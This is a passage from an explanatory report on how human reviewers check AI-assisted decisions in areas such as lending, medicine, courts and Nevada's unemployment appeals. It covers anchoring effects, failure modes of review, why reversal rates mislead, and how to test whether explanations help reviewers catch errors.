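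6. Decide, give reasons, and make sure that somebody corrects the record. Report any fault that could affect other people.

The third step comes before the fourth because an output can influence how people read the evidence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI summary of customer reviews and a selection of the actual reviews, in random order. The summary moved their opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if they read it first and 0.4 if they read it second. The customer reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries affected them, so asking a reviewer whether the summary swayed them is a poor safeguard.

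These participants were judging cameras and dog leashes, and the researchers had altered the summaries to make them clearly positive or negative. A reviewer has more to read than the participants did and must give reasons. But the British officials who read a summary of an asylum interview before the transcript were in a similar position to the participants.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and found AI useful as both a first and a second opinion, with no clear advantage in either order. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it after giving their own answers scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The three-point gap between the first two groups was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten points. On the final diagnosis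 and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better.

The AI alone scored at least as well as either group in that trial, so following it usually helped. But when a reviewer considers a challenge, somebody has already given a reason to think the output is wrong. Forming a view first therefore seems the better default for challenges, even if it isn't for ordinary diagnosis. It may add little time. Everett's physicians took an average of 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, though that difference could have been due to chance.

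The trial also showed that an AI's second opinion may not be independent. When physicians entered their answers first, the AI's analysis included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A reviewer should therefore keep their provisional answer out of anything the system can read.

Hiding the first human decision may matter just as much. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports an experiment in which four radiologists gave second readings of breast scans. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a human. This suggests that a reviewer could find a colleague's signed refusal harder to reverse than an AI prediction alone, although the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

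### How reviews fail

A review can repeat the first decision. If a second bank employee relies on the same wrong debt-to-income ratio in Aisha's file, they will refuse her mortgage too. A reviewer who reads only the refusal also can't discover what it left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI legal drafts, where a lawyer can find a missing authority only by redoing the research.

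Reviewers can also treat an output as a fact. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), an online experiment with 292 people, Sele and Chugunova let some participants adjust the recommendations they received. Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were the least accurate. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people relied more on an AI system's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide.

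Some reviews check only that the paperwork is complete, as when Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. In others, the reviewer can't override the system's result. Houston's school district told teachers it couldn't correct one score without recalculating everyone's.

An error may also never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs an organisation sends for review. If an agency sends only the outputs its system marks as uncertain, no reviewer will see the errors in the rest.

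The number of overrides includes cases where people reject correct advice, though organisations sometimes cite it as proof that their staff think independently. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

Research on judges shows that discretion can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. Walter (2023) describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that far fewer people would have gone to prison if judges had followed an algorithm's recommendations, with no loss of public safety. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that race was one predictor of when judges departed from the algorithm, but also that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. A reviewer therefore needs the power to disagree, along with a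 clear rule and a duty to give reasons.

Human review is a particularly weak defence against discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice equally often whether or not the system had been designed to be fair. Explanations may help, since Walter reports that in an experiment by Biermann and colleagues, more people recognised a biased algorithm when they had a simple explanation of it. But a reviewer who sees only one file usually can't detect a pattern across many people, so regulators still need to compare matched cases.

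### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In Nevada, AI has become part of the review itself. When somebody appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. The state's employment department had Google build a tool that reads the evidence from the hearing, checks it against the law and drafts the ruling. The referee has to approve the draft before it takes effect.

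The department wanted the tool because of a backlog. In 2024 it had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The department's chief information officer told Route Fifty (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025) that referees need specialised legal knowledge, so adding staff was not a simple solution.

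The backlog had subsided by March 2026, when the department was preparing to introduce the tool. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that accuracy problems had delayed the $2.6 million project. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. Director Christopher Sewell said the department had fixed both problems.

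A missing document is harder for a referee to notice than a wrong citation. The department could give referees a list of everything submitted at the hearing, marked to show which items the draft used.

Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. A simple case that used to take ten minutes would therefore take at least 15. A three-hour case could take 35 minutes or less, but probably only if the referee didn't go back through the evidence.

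The contract requires a success rate of 90%, meaning that state workers judge nine out of ten rulings correct. If the tool just meets this target, 1,000 drafts will include 100 wrong ones. Referees who caught 70 of them would still issue 30 wrong rulings. The 90% figure may overstate the tool's accuracy if the workers read each draft before deciding the right answer.

Sewell emphasised that a human reviews everything, and two state workers take part in each case. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll replies that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck in a process designed for speed. Nevada's referees do have an advantage over many reviewers because they hear the witnesses before they see the draft. This advantage would help more if they had to record a provisional decision at the end of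 the hearing.

People who appeal can't opt out of the tool's use, and their consent isn't required. A claimant who receives an unfavourable ruling should ask whether AI drafted it and which documents the draft used.

There is little public evidence on the tool's results. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a technology award, reported that the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75% and made decisions more consistent. But the department was still working on the tool's accuracy and hadn't yet introduced it, so these results can't describe routine use. The entry doesn't give an error rate, and as of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published figures on how often referees change the drafts.

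### Why a high reversal rate does not measure the error rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests. Patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and reviewers reverse 80. That 80% reversal rate is about the same as for Medicare Advantage appeals.

If reviewers check 100 of an insurer's 1,000 refusals and find 80 wrong, the error rate for all 1,000 could still be something other than 80% or 8%, because nobody has checked the other 900. To estimate the error rate among those, the insurer can have someone recheck 90 of them chosen at random. If 18 of the 90 are wrong, the error rate among the 900 is about 20%.

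| | Refusals | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 100 | 80 |
| Not appealed | 900 | About 180 (20% of 900) |
| Total | 1,000 | About 260 |

About 26% of the refusals were therefore wrong, and appeals caught 80 of the 260 errors, or 31%. Because the sample included only 90 refusals, the number of errors among the unappealed refusals could plausibly be from 120 to 260, so appeals would have caught between 24% and 40% of all errors. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers decided all 100 appeals correctly.

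The reversal rate can rise while the appeal system gets worse. If the insurer made appeals so difficult that only 40 patients with very strong cases persisted, and 38 of them won, the reversal rate would be 95%, but appeals would catch only 15% of the 260 errors. A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret, because the first decisions may have been good or the reviewers may have upheld decisions without checking them.

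If a defendant doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, which means the company that sued wins. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 Los Angeles debt cases that had ended this way. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before the judgment.

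Appeals would have been a poor way to find these errors, because defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases. The court's own checks weren't much better. It rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case on average.

In the audit, a reliable re-check took three research assistants, who examined each case independently. Their majority view counted as the correct answer. They spent an average of 14.1 minutes on a case and about 130 hours in total. An organisation that handles thousands of cases could do this for a sample. The people who check the sample shouldn't see the original decision until they have reached their own.

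### How to test whether an explanation is enough

An organisation can also test an explanation before using it, by giving people cases, some with known errors, and checking whether the explanation helps them find those errors. The task depends on the person's role. Affected people say whether they would ask for a review and why, clinicians accept or override the output, lawyers name the rule and the evidence, and reviewers uphold or reverse the decision.

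The test needs three measurements: errors found, correct decisions wrongly challenged, and time taken. Errors found can't be the only measure, because somebody who challenged every decision would get a perfect score. Suppose a lender tests three kinds of letter on 40 refusals, 10 of which are wrong, with these invented results:

| What people receive | Errors found (of 10) | Correct refusals challenged (of 30) | Minutes per case |
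|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal letter | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The letter and the model's main factors | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| The letter and a copy of the input data | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The list of factors mostly made people more suspicious. With it, they found one more error but raised six more false alarms. The input data were much more useful, though this might not hold if the errors were in the model rather than the file. The lender should therefore test with each kind of error it wants people to catch.

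A test of explanations should also include errors that are hard to spot, because almost any explanation would look good if all the errors were obvious. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, to report illegal online content. Advice that was nearly right reduced their accuracy the most, and advice that was clearly off-topic reduced it the least.

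The lender should decide in advance what result would be good enough for each role. An affected person only has to meet the trigger standard, so a few mistaken challenges are tolerable. A reviewer who reverses a correct decision does more harm than a person who makes a mistaken challenge.

Small tests can mislead. To detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of errors people find, the lender would need about 80 independent judgments of faulty cases for each kind of letter. If each person judges several cases, the lender would need more judgments, because some people are better at finding errors than others.

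No published study appears to have run this test with affected people, clinicians, lawyers and reviewers. Worledge and colleagues came closest, but they covered only one of these roles. They trained 66 law students to review debt cases from the Los Angeles court, with an AI assistant for half of the reviews. The assistant marked whether the case met each legal requirement and cited passages from the file.

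| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found defects that should have prevented judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Found defects that should have reduced the sum | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Wrongly rejected a case with no defect that should have prevented judgment | 18% | 9% |

(The counts come from the percentages that Worledge and colleagues reported.)

Students with the assistant were also about 26% faster per requirement, on average. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. The most serious defects were so rare that the difference in the first row is a single case. Students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, so the court's own staff might have done worse without the assistant and gained more from it.

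The experiment compared an AI assistant with no assistant. No group saw the recommendations without the citations that explained them, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed.

Other studies have tried parts of the method. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* compared different kinds of explanation and measured accuracy and time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts designed to make people stop and think, and measured missed errors and needless corrections in AI-written plans and drafts. People missed errors most often with "what if" prompts and least often with prompts about the AI's assumptions. Several of the experiments with clinicians also used outputs that the researchers knew were wrong.

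The largest gap is the lack of evidence from affected people. Holt knows whether she lives alone, and Lund knows which drug he stopped, so they can spot errors that a volunteer reading an invented file would miss. A clinic could study this by showing patients the AI-drafted notes of their own appointments and comparing the errors they report with the recordings. It would need the patients' permission and would have to correct every mistake it found.
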